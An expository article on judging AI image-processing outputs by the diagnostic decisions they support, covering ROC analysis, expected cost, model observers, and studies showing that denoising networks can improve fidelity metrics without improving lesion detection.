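# Judging AI outputs by the decisions they support

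## What it means to score an output by the decision it supports

Task-based assessment evaluates an image, a forecast, a text or any other output by how well someone performs a stated task with it. Medical physicists developed it for scanners. Evaluators of every kind of AI system now have to choose whether to score an output by its likeness to a reference, by how much people approve of it, or, as in task-based assessment, by the decisions people make with it.

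Likeness is the easiest to compute. A program can compare a clean scan with an AI-processed one pixel by pixel in a fraction of a second. This measures surface fidelity, meaning how closely an output matches a reference or looks right, whatever its use. Approval takes more work because people have to rate the outputs. Scoring decisions takes the most work because someone has to define the decision, collect cases with known answers, and count the errors an observer makes. Evaluators therefore often use likeness or approval as a proxy metric, a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the result they care about. A proxy does no harm as long as it ranks outputs in the same order as scoring the decisions would.

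### Measures of likeness

Imaging papers often use three fidelity metrics. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between each pixel and its counterpart in the reference image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the ratio of the largest possible pixel value to the RMSE, expressed on a logarithmic scale in decibels, so higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) averages, over small patches, how well two images agree in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

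A general measure of image quality makes sense for photographs and video because the end user is usually a person looking at a picture. Seshadrinathan, Pappas and colleagues (2009), in *Image Quality Assessment*, treat quality as something this viewer perceives. But a radiologist is looking for something specific that may fill a tiny part of the scan, and RMSE and PSNR give every pixel the same weight.

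RMSE and PSNR can favor an image that has lost a lesion over one that still shows it. Suppose an image of 256 by 256 pixels, with grey values from 0 to 255, contains a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. One program erases the lesion but reproduces everything else perfectly. Only 25 of the 65,536 pixels change, so the RMSE is 0.39 and the PSNR is about 56 decibels. Another program keeps the lesion but adds random noise everywhere, with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels. Its RMSE is 5 and its PSNR is about 34 decibels. The noisy image scores worse on both measures, but the lesion can still be found in it because its contrast is four times the standard deviation of the noise.

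*Objective task-based evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical imaging methods* (Jha, Myers and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI method for reconstructing whole-body PET scans, which map where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The method did about as well as the conventional one on fidelity metrics, but on the task of detecting lesions it led to false negatives, because it blurred some lesions and lost others, and to false positives, because it introduced spurious patterns of low uptake. *Benchmarking deep learning-based reconstruction methods for photoacoustic computed tomography* notes that fidelity metrics quantify certain properties of an image, but that these do not always correlate with its usefulness for a given diagnosis. Jha and colleagues think researchers keep using fidelity metrics partly because they assume that task-based evaluation always requires a slow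 and expensive clinical study.

### The four components

The framework from Jha and colleagues has four components: a task, a population of cases together with the process that produced the images, an observer, and a figure of merit.

The task must be an inference about the patient rather than the image. It may be classification (is there a tumour?), estimation (how large is it?) or both. *Task-based measures of image quality and their relation to radiation dose* (Barrett, Myers and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference between patient and image with tumours that take up a tracer unevenly. This unevenness can help predict how a patient will respond to treatment, so researchers have proposed measuring it from scans. But noise can make a uniform tumour look patchy, and a blurry scanner can make a patchy one look uniform, so a measure of the image's texture may have little to do with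 the tumour. The difficulty of the task depends on what the observer knows beforehand. Deciding whether a lesion of known shape is present at a known spot is much easier than finding one of unknown size somewhere in the chest. Jha and colleagues prefer tasks with realistic variation.

The population matters because performance is an average over cases. Jha and colleagues ask evaluators to account for sex, age, ethnicity and how common the disease is, and to report the scanners and settings used. The mix of cases matters even within one disease, since a test set full of advanced tumours will make almost any scanner look good.

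The observer is the person or model that makes the decision from the output. For images that people will read, trained readers are the gold standard, and Jha and colleagues insist that a study test the readers' diagnoses rather than their opinions of image quality or ease of interpretation. Because readers are expensive and a study may need thousands of images, researchers also use model observers, which are formulas that turn an image into a single number. The ideal observer uses all the information in the data, so it sets the upper limit on task performance. It is often too hard to compute, so many studies use a linear observer such as the Hotelling observer instead. For a decision about scanner hardware, Jha and colleagues recommend an ideal or near-ideal observer working on the raw data, since this isolates what the machine records. For software whose images go to a radiologist, they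 recommend radiologists or a model that mimics human vision. If both the imaging method and the observer are AI systems, evaluators should design and validate the two independently.

The figure of merit, the single number that summarises performance on the task, also depends on how the output will be used. Suppose a program measures tumour volume and always reads 10% too high. That error matters to a doctor who needs the volume itself. If the doctor only wants to separate patients likely to respond to treatment from the rest, and the error is the same in both groups, it hardly matters. Random scatter is the bigger problem then, because it makes the two groups' measurements overlap.

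With all four components in place, a study can conclude that, for detecting a given defect in a given population with a given observer, the figure of merit rose from one value to another, with a stated uncertainty. Without them the number is hard to interpret, because an image has no single score. The National Academies' *IDR Team Summary 2*, from a conference on imaging science, points out that the same image may earn different figures of merit from different observers doing different tasks. Tuning a system for one user can therefore leave another no better off.

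### From a disk in noise to a general method

In 1948 the physicist Albert Rose studied when a person can detect a flat-topped disk in white noise, which is random variation with no pattern. This tied the quality of an image to whether someone could see a particular thing in it. Later work connected this idea to detector physics. Robert Wagner and a colleague described a scanner's noise by its noise-equivalent quanta, roughly the number of photons a perfect detector would need to produce an equally noisy image, calculated separately for coarse and fine detail. *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* explains that this quantity proved useful because, for a known signal and a linear imaging system, one can use it and the signal's spectrum to calculate how well the ideal observer can detect the signal.

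An ideal observer is a mathematical construct, however, and human doctors diagnose patients. In *Is ideal-observer signal-to-noise ratio a good predictor of human performance?* (1985), Kyle Myers, Harrison Barrett and others argued that an ideal-observer score is meaningful for a medical image only if it predicts how well people do on the same task. To test whether it does, they generated images that had different noise textures but on which the ideal observer would do equally well. If people did worse with some textures than with others, the ideal-observer score would not be a sufficient guide to human performance.

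Rose's disk also sat on a plain background, which a body does not provide. *Objective assessment of image quality* (Barrett, 1990) treated performance as limited by both quantum noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons, and variation between the objects being scanned. Barrett and colleagues later wrote the total variation in a set of images as the sum of a term for the noise and a term for the differences between patients. A larger radiation dose makes the noise relatively smaller but does not reduce the differences between patients. *Human and quasi-Bayesian observers of images limited by quantum noise* (Myers, Wagner and colleagues, 1994) compared people with near-ideal observers on tasks that combined noise, biological variation and artifacts from incomplete data.

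Barrett and Myers gathered the theory into a textbook, *Foundations of Image Science*, in 2004. By 2023, universities, manufacturers and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were all using the approach, according to *State of the art in the task-based assessment of medical imaging systems*, a review for a medical imaging conference. The review also describes an FDA project that simulated every part of a clinical trial comparing two kinds of breast X-ray, using digital breasts, simulated scanners and model observers. The simulation found a difference between the two systems that was consistent with the original trial's result, at a fraction of the cost. This partly answers the complaint that task-based studies are too expensive, at least where the physics is understood well enough to simulate.

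### Hits, misses and the ROC curve

When the task is to decide whether a condition is present, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Observer decides "present" | Hit (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| Observer decides "absent" | Miss (false negative) | Correct rejection (true negative) |

The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that the observer catches, hits / (hits + misses). The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that the observer wrongly flags, false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections). Doctors call the true-positive rate "sensitivity" and call one minus the false-positive rate "specificity".

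The percentage of correct decisions is a poor summary of the table. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006) gives the standard reason. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have a disease, a system that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. The percentage also does not show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms, which usually have very different consequences.

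Reporting the two rates separately fixes this, but often one test has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity, so it is unclear which is better. Metz's solution starts with two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest suspicion, while the other waits for stronger signs. The first catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsies. Both see the same things in the images and differ only in their threshold, the level of suspicion at which they act.

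The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates an observer's skill from the threshold the observer uses. It plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. An observer who guesses produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, while a perfect observer produces a line that runs straight up the left side and then along the top. The two radiologists are at different points on the same curve, and a more informative image would raise the whole curve.

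The area under the curve (AUC) condenses it to one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfection. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Metz adds that one can also read it as the average sensitivity over all possible specificities. Where the observer's scores follow a bell curve in each group, Barrett and colleagues give a formula for it:

AUC = ½ + ½ erf(d / 2)

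Here erf is the error function, and d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. The AUC is 0.76 when d is 1 and 0.92 when d is 2.

One weakness of the AUC is that it averages over every threshold, including ones that no clinic would use. Jha and colleagues note that an actual clinic works at one point on the curve. Two curves that cross can have the same area even though one is higher at some false-positive rates and lower at others. Metz warns that the curve with the smaller area may even be higher in the range that matters clinically.

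### Expected cost

Choosing that point means assigning a loss to each kind of error. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, and that an observer can use either output A or output B. Each false alarm is a loss of 1 unit, and the loss for a miss is not yet set.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Misses among 100 positive cases | 20 | 5 |
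| False alarms among 900 negative cases | 90 | 270 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 490 | 370 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 | 190 | 295 |

B is the better output if the penalty for a miss is 20, and A is better if it is 5. The ranking changes at 12, where both outputs have a total penalty of 330. The outputs are the same in each case, so we can't say which is better until we know the decision they support, including the penalties for its errors. Percentage correct doesn't help, because calling every case negative would score 90%, higher than A's 89% and B's 72.5%, while missing all 100 positives.

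The general rule behind the table is that the expected cost per case equals

p × (1 − TPR) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × FPR × (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the share of positive cases and TPR and FPR are the two rates. Barrett and colleagues state the same rule in terms of utility, the desirability of an outcome, and for any number of classes: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up. Together, the available actions, the possible states of the world, their probabilities, the utilities and the information at hand make up what theorists call a decision problem. The share of positives matters as much as the costs. With 10 positive cases in 1,000 instead of 100, and the same two rates, a miss would have to cost 132 before B became the better choice.

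The table fixes the observer's threshold for each output, but an observer may be free to move it. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, A's rates imply an AUC of 0.933 and B's an AUC of 0.937, so the two outputs lie on almost the same ROC curve. An observer using A could accept a false-positive rate of 0.30 and catch about 94.5% of the positives. At a miss cost of 20, that would reduce the total cost from 490 to about 380, close to B's 370. Most of the difference between A and B would then come from the observer's choice of threshold, and little from the information in the outputs. Metz's general result is that if one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, it is better whatever the costs, provided the observer chooses the threshold well. If the curves cross, which one is better depends on the costs.

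Barrett and colleagues use mammography to show how the consequences of errors should set the threshold for flagging a possible cancer. If a false alarm only leads to a second test, a clinician can use a lenient threshold and miss few cancers, but if it leads to unnecessary surgery, the threshold should be stricter. This adjustment is easier when the output gives calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event happens.

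The main objection to expected cost is that people don't agree on the costs. Metz calls the approach theoretically attractive but says people rarely use it because of this disagreement. Barrett and colleagues reply that comparing two systems does not require exact figures. An evaluator can choose reasonable values, apply them to both systems, and then vary them to see whether the ranking changes. In the example above, experts who put the cost of a miss anywhere between 15 and 40 would all choose B. The reply is weaker when the plausible range includes the point where the ranking changes, but the evaluator then at least learns what the disagreement is about.

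One of the groups at the National Academies conference complained that an ROC curve counts all failures equally, although missing a large tumour in a dangerous place is far worse than producing a jumbled image that anyone would recognise as faulty and discard. Assigning the same penalty to every miss has the same defect. Evaluators can penalise some kinds of miss more than others, but they then need enough of the rare, grave cases to measure how often each kind occurs. A good average can also hide poor results on those cases.

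Evaluators also have to choose how far beyond the decision to look. Metz, like Barrett and colleagues, uses a six-level scale for judging a diagnostic test: technical quality (such as resolution and noise), diagnostic accuracy, the effect on the doctor's thinking, the effect on treatment, the patient's health, and the benefit to society. The AUC belongs to the second level. Barrett and colleagues place expected utility at the third because it takes account of what a diagnosis is good for. Patients care most about the fifth, but a definitive result there requires a randomised trial, which raises practical and ethical difficulties. Most imaging studies stop at diagnostic accuracy, which Metz describes as the lowest level that includes a human observer and often the highest at which rigorous methods are practical.

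## Denoised heart scans and the detection of defects

Doctors use myocardial perfusion imaging to check whether blood reaches every part of the heart muscle. They inject a radioactive tracer, which the muscle takes up from the blood. A camera moves around the patient's chest and counts the photons that come out, and a computer turns the counts into a three-dimensional image. This method is called single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT). Muscle with a poor blood supply takes up less tracer and shows up as a dark patch, called a perfusion defect. The main purpose of the scan is to find these defects.

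A smaller dose of tracer would expose the patient to less radiation, and a shorter scan would leave less time for the patient to move. Either change gives the camera fewer photons to count, which makes the image noisier. To reduce this noise, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the normal-dose image from a low-dose one, a step called denoising. They usually train the network to minimise the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, and then evaluate it with RMSE and SSIM. Almost any successfully trained network will therefore improve the RMSE, but that doesn't mean anyone will find more defects using the denoised images.

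### A virtual trial with 4,800 patients

To find out, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) ran a virtual clinical trial, described in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*. They simulated the patients, the scanner and the reader, as the FDA project on breast X-rays did. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers knew for certain which ones had a defect.

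The team simulated 4,800 patients with varied bodies, hearts and tracer uptake, and split them into four groups of 1,200. Half the patients in each group had a defect, and each group had a different type. The larger defects had a contrast of 50% and covered 120 degrees of the left ventricle's wall. The smaller ones had a contrast of 25% and covered 90 degrees. Both sizes occurred on the front wall and the lower wall. The team then simulated scans at the normal dose and at 20, 15, 10 and 5% of it. For each of the sixteen combinations of defect type and low dose, they trained a separate network on 200 pairs of images and tested it on another 400.

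RMSE and SSIM improved significantly for every defect type at every dose, but AUC did not. The ROC curves before and after denoising almost overlapped.

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about how much denoising harmed detection. According to its abstract, denoising "often degraded" detection, but the results section reports no statistically significant difference in AUC at any dose or for any defect. The model observer's signal-to-noise ratio did fall for every defect type, which suggests a loss. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.8 from 400 positive and 400 negative cases has a standard error of about 0.016. The trial could therefore easily have missed a drop of 0.01 or 0.02, and the safest conclusion is that denoising did not improve detection.

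In two scans at 20% of the normal dose, the network removed a real defect that was visible in both the normal-dose image and its noisy input. In two scans of healthy hearts, it created a dark patch that looked like a defect. All four denoised images look smoother and, at first glance, closer to the normal-dose scan. Yu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and do not report how often each error happened.

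### The channelized Hotelling observer

Yu and colleagues used the channelized Hotelling observer as their model observer. It is a reduced version of the Hotelling observer, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If **g** is the list of pixel values and **w** the list of weights, the score is **w**ᵀ**g**.

Good weights make the average score with a defect very different from the average score without one, relative to the random spread of the scores. Let **Δ** be the average image with a defect minus the average image without one. Let **K** be the covariance matrix, which records how much each pixel varies and how each pair of pixels varies together. The squared signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the score is then

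SNR² = (**w**ᵀ**Δ**)² / (**w**ᵀ**Kw**)

To find the best weights, write **a** = **K**^½ **w** and **b** = **K**^−½ **Δ**. The ratio becomes (**a**ᵀ**b**)² / (**a**ᵀ**a**), which can't exceed **b**ᵀ**b** and equals it when **a** and **b** point in the same direction. That happens when **w** = **K**⁻¹**Δ**, which gives

SNR² = **Δ**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**Δ**

The observer looks for the average defect, but it gives less weight to parts of the image that vary a lot anyway and subtracts noise that neighbouring pixels share.

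**K** is hard to estimate because a region of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixel values, so its covariance matrix has more than a million entries. The channelized version first reduces the image to a few numbers. The channels are filters that respond to different bands of spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, and experiments on human vision suggest that people process images similarly. Yu and colleagues used five channels centred on the defect, each covering a band twice as wide as the one before. This reduced each image to five numbers and **K** to a five-by-five matrix. The formula for the SNR stays the same, but **Δ** and **K** now describe the channel outputs.

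One more step shows what a denoiser does to this observer. The eigenvectors **u**ₘ of **K** are combinations of channels whose random variations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λₘ is the variance of each combination. If αₘ = **u**ₘᵀ**Δ** is the mean difference along that combination, then

SNR² = **Δ**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**Δ** = Σ αₘ² / λₘ

With the SNR in place of d, the earlier error-function formula for the AUC equals Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The √2 appears because the AUC depends on the difference between two random scores, which has twice the variance of either one.

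Suppose two combinations have mean differences of 2 and 1 and variances of 4 and 1. SNR² is 4/4 + 1/1 = 2, and the AUC is Φ(1) = 0.84. A denoiser then cuts both variances by three quarters, which halves the standard deviation of the noise. Whether detection improves depends on how much of the mean differences the denoiser preserves.

| | Before denoising | 60% of the difference left | 50% left | 40% left |
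|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences | 2, 1 | 1.2, 0.6 | 1, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Variances | 4, 1 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 0.25 | 1, 0.25 |
| SNR² | 2 | 2.88 | 2 | 1.28 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The noise is equally weak in the last three columns, so all three images look cleaner than the original. At 50% the denoiser has halved both the signal and the noise, and the AUC doesn't change. At 40% it has removed more signal than noise, and the AUC falls to 0.79.

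Yu and colleagues found in their trial that denoising lowered the eigenvalues. That alone would have improved detection, but denoising also shrank the mean difference between hearts with and without a defect, which cancelled the benefit. They compare the network to a low-pass filter, which smooths away fine detail along with noise.

This analysis relies on the formula being a good substitute for a doctor. Two earlier studies found that it matches human performance on this task, at around a tenth of the usual photon count. But those studies, from 1999 and 2002, predate denoising with deep networks, so they do not establish that a network's smoothing affects human performance and the formula's results in the same way. The formula is also given the location of the possible defect, whereas a doctor has to search the whole heart. Yu and colleagues tested only one kind of network and explicitly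 decline to draw conclusions about deep-learning denoisers in general.

### What processing can add

The failure to improve detection would be no surprise for an ideal observer. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something else. If y is the patient's true condition, x the scan and z a denoised scan computed from x, then

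I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the corresponding result for decisions between two classes: the best possible classifier makes at least as many errors with z as with x. This is because an observer who has the original scan could always run the denoiser as well. Swapping the original for the denoised version takes options away and adds none.

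Training on many other patients gives a network outside knowledge of what a heart looks like. This knowledge adds nothing for the ideal observer, which by definition already has the exact statistics of the population.

Real observers don't know those statistics, and denoising can help them. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that learns the average image of each class from examples and assigns a new image to the nearer average. This classifier becomes ideal with unlimited examples, but they prove that with any finite number, some form of preprocessing reduces its error. For 1,000-pixel images, ten training examples per class, and classes that an ideal observer would confuse 2.3% of the time, their approximate formula gives an error rate of about 30% on the raw images. If preprocessing first reduces each image to 100 numbers without losing any of the difference between the classes, the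 error rate falls to about 10%. The raw images contain the same information about the classes, but the classifier has too few examples to make full use of it.

A doctor is a limited observer, so under the theorem Yu and colleagues' denoiser could help but was not guaranteed to.

*Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared stronger and weaker observers on the same simulated images, which showed a faint spot on a lumpy background. The observers were an ideal observer approximated by a neural network, the Hotelling observer, a channelized version of it, and a simple matched filter that uses **Δ** but ignores **K**. The denoisers had between 3 and 13 layers, and the deeper ones scored better on the fidelity metrics. One design reduced the RMSE from 75.4 to 13.1 with 3 layers and to 11.5 with 13. Yet all four observers did better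 on the original noisy images, and the ideal and Hotelling observers got worse as the denoiser got deeper. The two weaker observers were less sensitive to depth. Li and colleagues infer that the networks had damaged the statistical structure of the noise, which the matched filter does not use.

They also found that a simplified 15-layer linear network lost the information only at its last layer, which combines many internal feature maps into a single picture. For a Hotelling observer, the AUC was 0.638 on the noisy images and stayed there through the intermediate layers, then fell to 0.616 at the last layer.

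Denoising reduced the observer's ability to detect the spot most when the spot was small, and had almost no effect when it was large. Li and colleagues attribute this to the MSE, which, like the RMSE, hardly changes when a small spot disappears. In the one case they found where denoising helped, a shallow neural-network observer detected more after a three-layer denoiser had cleaned the images. The benefit disappeared when either network was deeper.

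### Other scanners and newer denoisers

In some simulations, denoising harms detection much more clearly than in the 2023 trial. Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022), in *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, simulated a simpler two-dimensional scanner and inserted circular signals of five sizes and four contrasts. Denoising almost halved the RMSE, from 0.056 to 0.030, and raised the SSIM from 0.40 to 0.77, but the AUC for detecting the signals fell from 0.805 to 0.665. Detection did not improve for any of the twenty signal types, although at the highest contrast the loss shrank as the signals got larger.

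Results for computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-rays, are similar but less dramatic. Kc and Zeng (2024), in *Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer*, tested eight denoisers at the FDA, five of them neural networks. On scans at a quarter of the normal dose, six of the eight raised the PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 decibels. Kc and Zeng then measured how well a channelized observer could detect four faint disks in a simulated test object. Some denoisers improved detection slightly and others worsened it, but none made a substantial difference, and detection remained worse than at the normal dose. One weakness is that they measured PSNR on a real patient's scans but detection on uniform backgrounds. The networks were trained on patient scans and may behave differently on an object with no anatomy.

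*One Step Is Optimal* (Sereda and Jha, 2026) complicates this picture. Sereda and Jha inserted artificial lesions into abdominal CT scans and compared several network designs and training methods. (This is Debesh Jha, not the Abhinav Jha of the SPECT studies.) Networks trained on matched full-dose scans raised PSNR by about 4 decibels. But for the most visible lesions, which were 160 Hounsfield units (CT's scale of X-ray absorption) brighter than their surroundings, the observer's SNR fell in all 27 runs, by 7 to 8% on average. They present this as evidence that fidelity metrics are not enough.

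The loss matters little for an actual decision, however. Before denoising, the SNR for these lesions was 6.06. By the AUC formula above, both that and an SNR 7% lower correspond to an AUC that rounds to 1.000, so nobody would miss such a lesion either way. The hard-to-see lesions had a contrast of 40 units and an SNR of 1.51, or an AUC of about 0.86. For these lesions, the networks trained on full-dose scans raised the SNR by 2.4%, which is roughly what a full dose would have achieved. That closed the gap, but the gap was small because the noisy scans at this dose were already almost as good as the full-dose ones. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose doses so low that noise limited detection, which gave their denoiser much more room to improve it.

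Sereda and Jha also looked for lesion-like patterns in places without a lesion and found no clear increase. They caution that this doesn't rule out other kinds of invented structure. Their detection results are for conventional convolutional networks, though a transformer showed a similar loss. They also tested whether flow-based denoisers, which belong to the same broad family as image generators, invented lesions, but not how they affected the detection of real ones. No human readers assessed the images.

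### Training with the task in the loss

If training on MSE teaches a network to discard defects, one remedy is to penalise it for doing so. Rahman, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DEMIST*, added a second term to the loss:

total loss = MSE + β × (error in the channel outputs)

The second term, weighted by the constant β, is the mean squared difference between the channel outputs of the denoised image and those of the normal-dose image, with the channels centred on the defect. Rahman and colleagues used real scans instead of digital patients. They took scans that doctors had read as normal, inserted artificial defects into some of them, and simulated doses of 25, 12.5 and 6.25% of the normal dose.

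With β set to zero, the network generally did no better than leaving the low-dose images alone, as in the virtual trial, but this time on real anatomy. With the extra term, the AUC was significantly higher than with β set to zero or with no denoising at all three doses, though still lower than at the normal dose. The eigenvalue analysis explains the difference between the networks, since both reduced the noise variances λₘ but only the one with the extra term kept the mean differences αₘ.

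The two networks had similar RMSE and SSIM scores. At the lowest dose, the plain network had the better RMSE (5.00, against 5.58 for the network that preserved the defects), so anyone choosing by RMSE would have picked the network with the worse detection performance.

This may amount to teaching to the test, because the network learns to preserve the same channel outputs that the observer uses for its decisions. Rahman and colleagues got the same ranking with a different model observer, but it also used channels. Human readers are a better check. In *SPASHT*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar loss to faster scans that use fewer camera positions. The AUC of a channelized observer improved significantly with a sixth, a third and half of the usual positions. Four trained readers then rated 60 cases made with a third of the positions, and they also detected defects better in enhanced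 images than in unenhanced ones. The study is small and the defects were artificial, but it is evidence that the gain isn't limited to observers that use the channels in the loss.

Li, Li and Anastasio (2022), in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*, varied the balance between the two loss terms for simulated low-dose CT images of lung nodules. They first trained a network on MSE alone, then retrained its last few layers with an observer's errors in the loss, because earlier work had located the damage in those layers. AUC rose with the weight given to the task. With three layers retrained and 99% of the weight on the task, the RMSE rose from 1.34 to 2.11 and the images became visibly blurred. With 70% on the task, much of the improvement in detection remained and the RMSE was only 1.36. A blurrier image can therefore be more useful, at least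 for an observer trained on such images.

A more serious problem is that the network learns one task. Li, Li and Anastasio trained denoisers on nodules that always appeared in the same place and tested them on nodules that could be anywhere in the lung. Detection was much worse than with a denoiser trained for the harder task. Switching from random positions to a fixed one did much less harm, so they recommend training on the more complex task. In a hospital, a radiologist looking for nodules may also need to notice a fracture or an enlarged lymph node, and a loss built around nodules does not train the network to preserve either.

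The observer can change as well as the task. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this "observer-shift" and examine it alongside changes of task in *Investigating the impact of data consistency in task-informed learned image reconstruction method*. Their method works earlier, when the computer first forms the image from the scanner's measurements. It keeps the part of the image that the measurements determine and lets the network fill in only the rest, with whatever makes the signal easier to detect. This limits how far the network can depart from the data, but the scanner never measured the details the network adds.

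## Accelerated MRI and the choice of observer

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow because the scanner measures spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, one line at a time in a grid called k-space. A computer then converts the grid into an image. Skipping lines shortens the scan, but a plain reconstruction from the remaining lines contains aliasing, in which ghost copies of the anatomy overlap the real one. A neural network can learn to remove the ghosts and fill in the skipped data. The practical question is how much data a scan can skip and still produce good enough images.

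### Twofold or threefold acceleration

Herman, Roca and colleagues (2024), in *Task-based assessment for neural networks*, compared two-, three-, four- and fivefold acceleration. They took complete brain scans from a public dataset and deleted lines from them, always keeping the 16 central lines, which carry the coarse structure, and every second, third, fourth or fifth of the rest. The actual acceleration was therefore slightly lower than the nominal figure, at 1.90 for "twofold" and 2.71 for "threefold". They then restored the images with a U-Net, a widely used type of image-processing network.

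For the detection task, Herman, Roca and colleagues added a faint blurred dot to the centre of some test images. Four trained readers, none of them radiologists, saw two images at a time and tried to pick the one with the dot, 200 times for each setting. The table gives the results from their 2022 preprint for a network they trained on 4,000 images to minimise MSE. NRMSE is the RMSE divided by the root mean square of the reference image, and lower is better.

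| Acceleration | SSIM | NRMSE | Readers' correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 94.5% |
| Twofold | 0.901 | 0.114 | 92.8% |
| Threefold | 0.910 | 0.108 | 79.9% |
| Fourfold | 0.825 | 0.153 | 77.6% |
| Fivefold | 0.805 | 0.163 | 67.6% |

Herman and colleagues' rule is to accelerate as far as possible before quality drops steeply. SSIM and NRMSE are slightly better at threefold than at twofold and clearly worse at fourfold, so applying the rule to either metric selects threefold acceleration. The readers' performance fell by 13 percentage points between twofold and threefold, so applying it to their performance selects twofold. The results were the same for a second network, trained to maximise SSIM. If scan time is proportional to the number of lines, a ten-minute scan would take about 5.3 minutes at the readers' setting and 3.7 minutes at the metrics' setting.

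The metrics average over an image of 320 by 320 pixels, while the dot covers about a dozen. The training images contained no such dots, so the network was not trained to preserve them. Looking at a few examples would not have revealed the problem either. Herman and colleagues note that threefold acceleration seems acceptable in their sample images, but the dot is much harder to see against some backgrounds than others, so one has to test many.

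A channelized Hotelling observer would also have led to choosing threefold acceleration in an earlier version of *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, a 2021 conference abstract in which the same group trained the network on only 500 images. The observer's performance first worsened sharply at fourfold, as did SSIM and NRMSE, while the human readers' results again supported twofold. Herman and colleagues chose channels that approximate the ideal observer rather than human vision. The model observer probably did better than people at threefold because it has the exact covariance of the backgrounds and can discount recurring artifacts that confuse a person. If so, the threefold images still contained evidence of the dot that people couldn't use.

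Twofold acceleration is not a general limit for brain MRI. Herman and colleagues made the dot barely bright enough for people to detect, and a brighter dot might still be detectable at higher acceleration. Their U-Net also worked only on finished images, whereas many newer networks compare their output with the measured lines. "Before a steep loss" is a rule of thumb that doesn't account for the harm of a missed lesion or the burden of a longer scan.

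### The two-alternative forced-choice test

Picking which of two images contains the signal is a two-alternative forced-choice test. The share of correct choices equals the AUC, so the readers' 79.9% is an AUC of about 0.80.

To see why, suppose the reader gives each image a private score for how likely it is to contain the dot, and picks the higher one. If the image without the dot scores t, the reader is right whenever the other image scores above t. The chance of that is the true-positive rate at threshold t, TPR(t). Let p₀(t) be the distribution of scores for images without the dot. Averaging over it gives

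proportion correct = ∫ TPR(t) p₀(t) dt

Lowering the threshold by a small step dt flags an additional fraction p₀(t)dt of the images without a dot, which moves the point on the ROC curve to the right by the same amount. The integral therefore adds up the curve's height over its whole width, which gives the area under the curve. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* gives the same derivation for nerve signals.

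For example, suppose three images with the dot score 8, 5 and 3, and three without it score 6, 4 and 1. The image with the dot scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the proportion correct is 0.67. On the ROC curve, the true-positive rates at thresholds of 6, 4 and 1 are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their average is also 0.67.

The equality holds if the reader judges each image on its own and doesn't favour the left or right side. The test is convenient because it needs no rating scale or threshold. The lack of a threshold is also its main difference from the clinic, where a doctor has one patient's scan and must decide how much suspicion is enough.

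A percentage near the top of the scale can make a loss look small. By the earlier formula AUC = Φ(SNR/√2), the fall from 92.8% to 79.9% corresponds to a 43% drop in SNR, from about 2.06 to 1.18.

### Tasks that include finding the signal

The readers in Herman and colleagues' study knew that any dot would be in the centre. Radiologists usually have to search. If they call a scan abnormal because of a harmless spot and miss the real lesion, an ordinary ROC curve still counts the call as correct.

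The localization ROC (LROC) curve removes this credit. In Lin and Gifford (2026), *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, readers gave a confidence rating and marked the most suspicious place with a mouse. A true positive counted only if the mark was close enough to the lesion, so even at the most lenient threshold, the curve rises only to the share of lesions the reader located correctly. A reader who guesses among J equally likely places has a true-positive rate of 1/J times the false-positive rate, so the area under the curve is 1/(2J). With 50 places, that is 0.01 instead of the usual 0.5.

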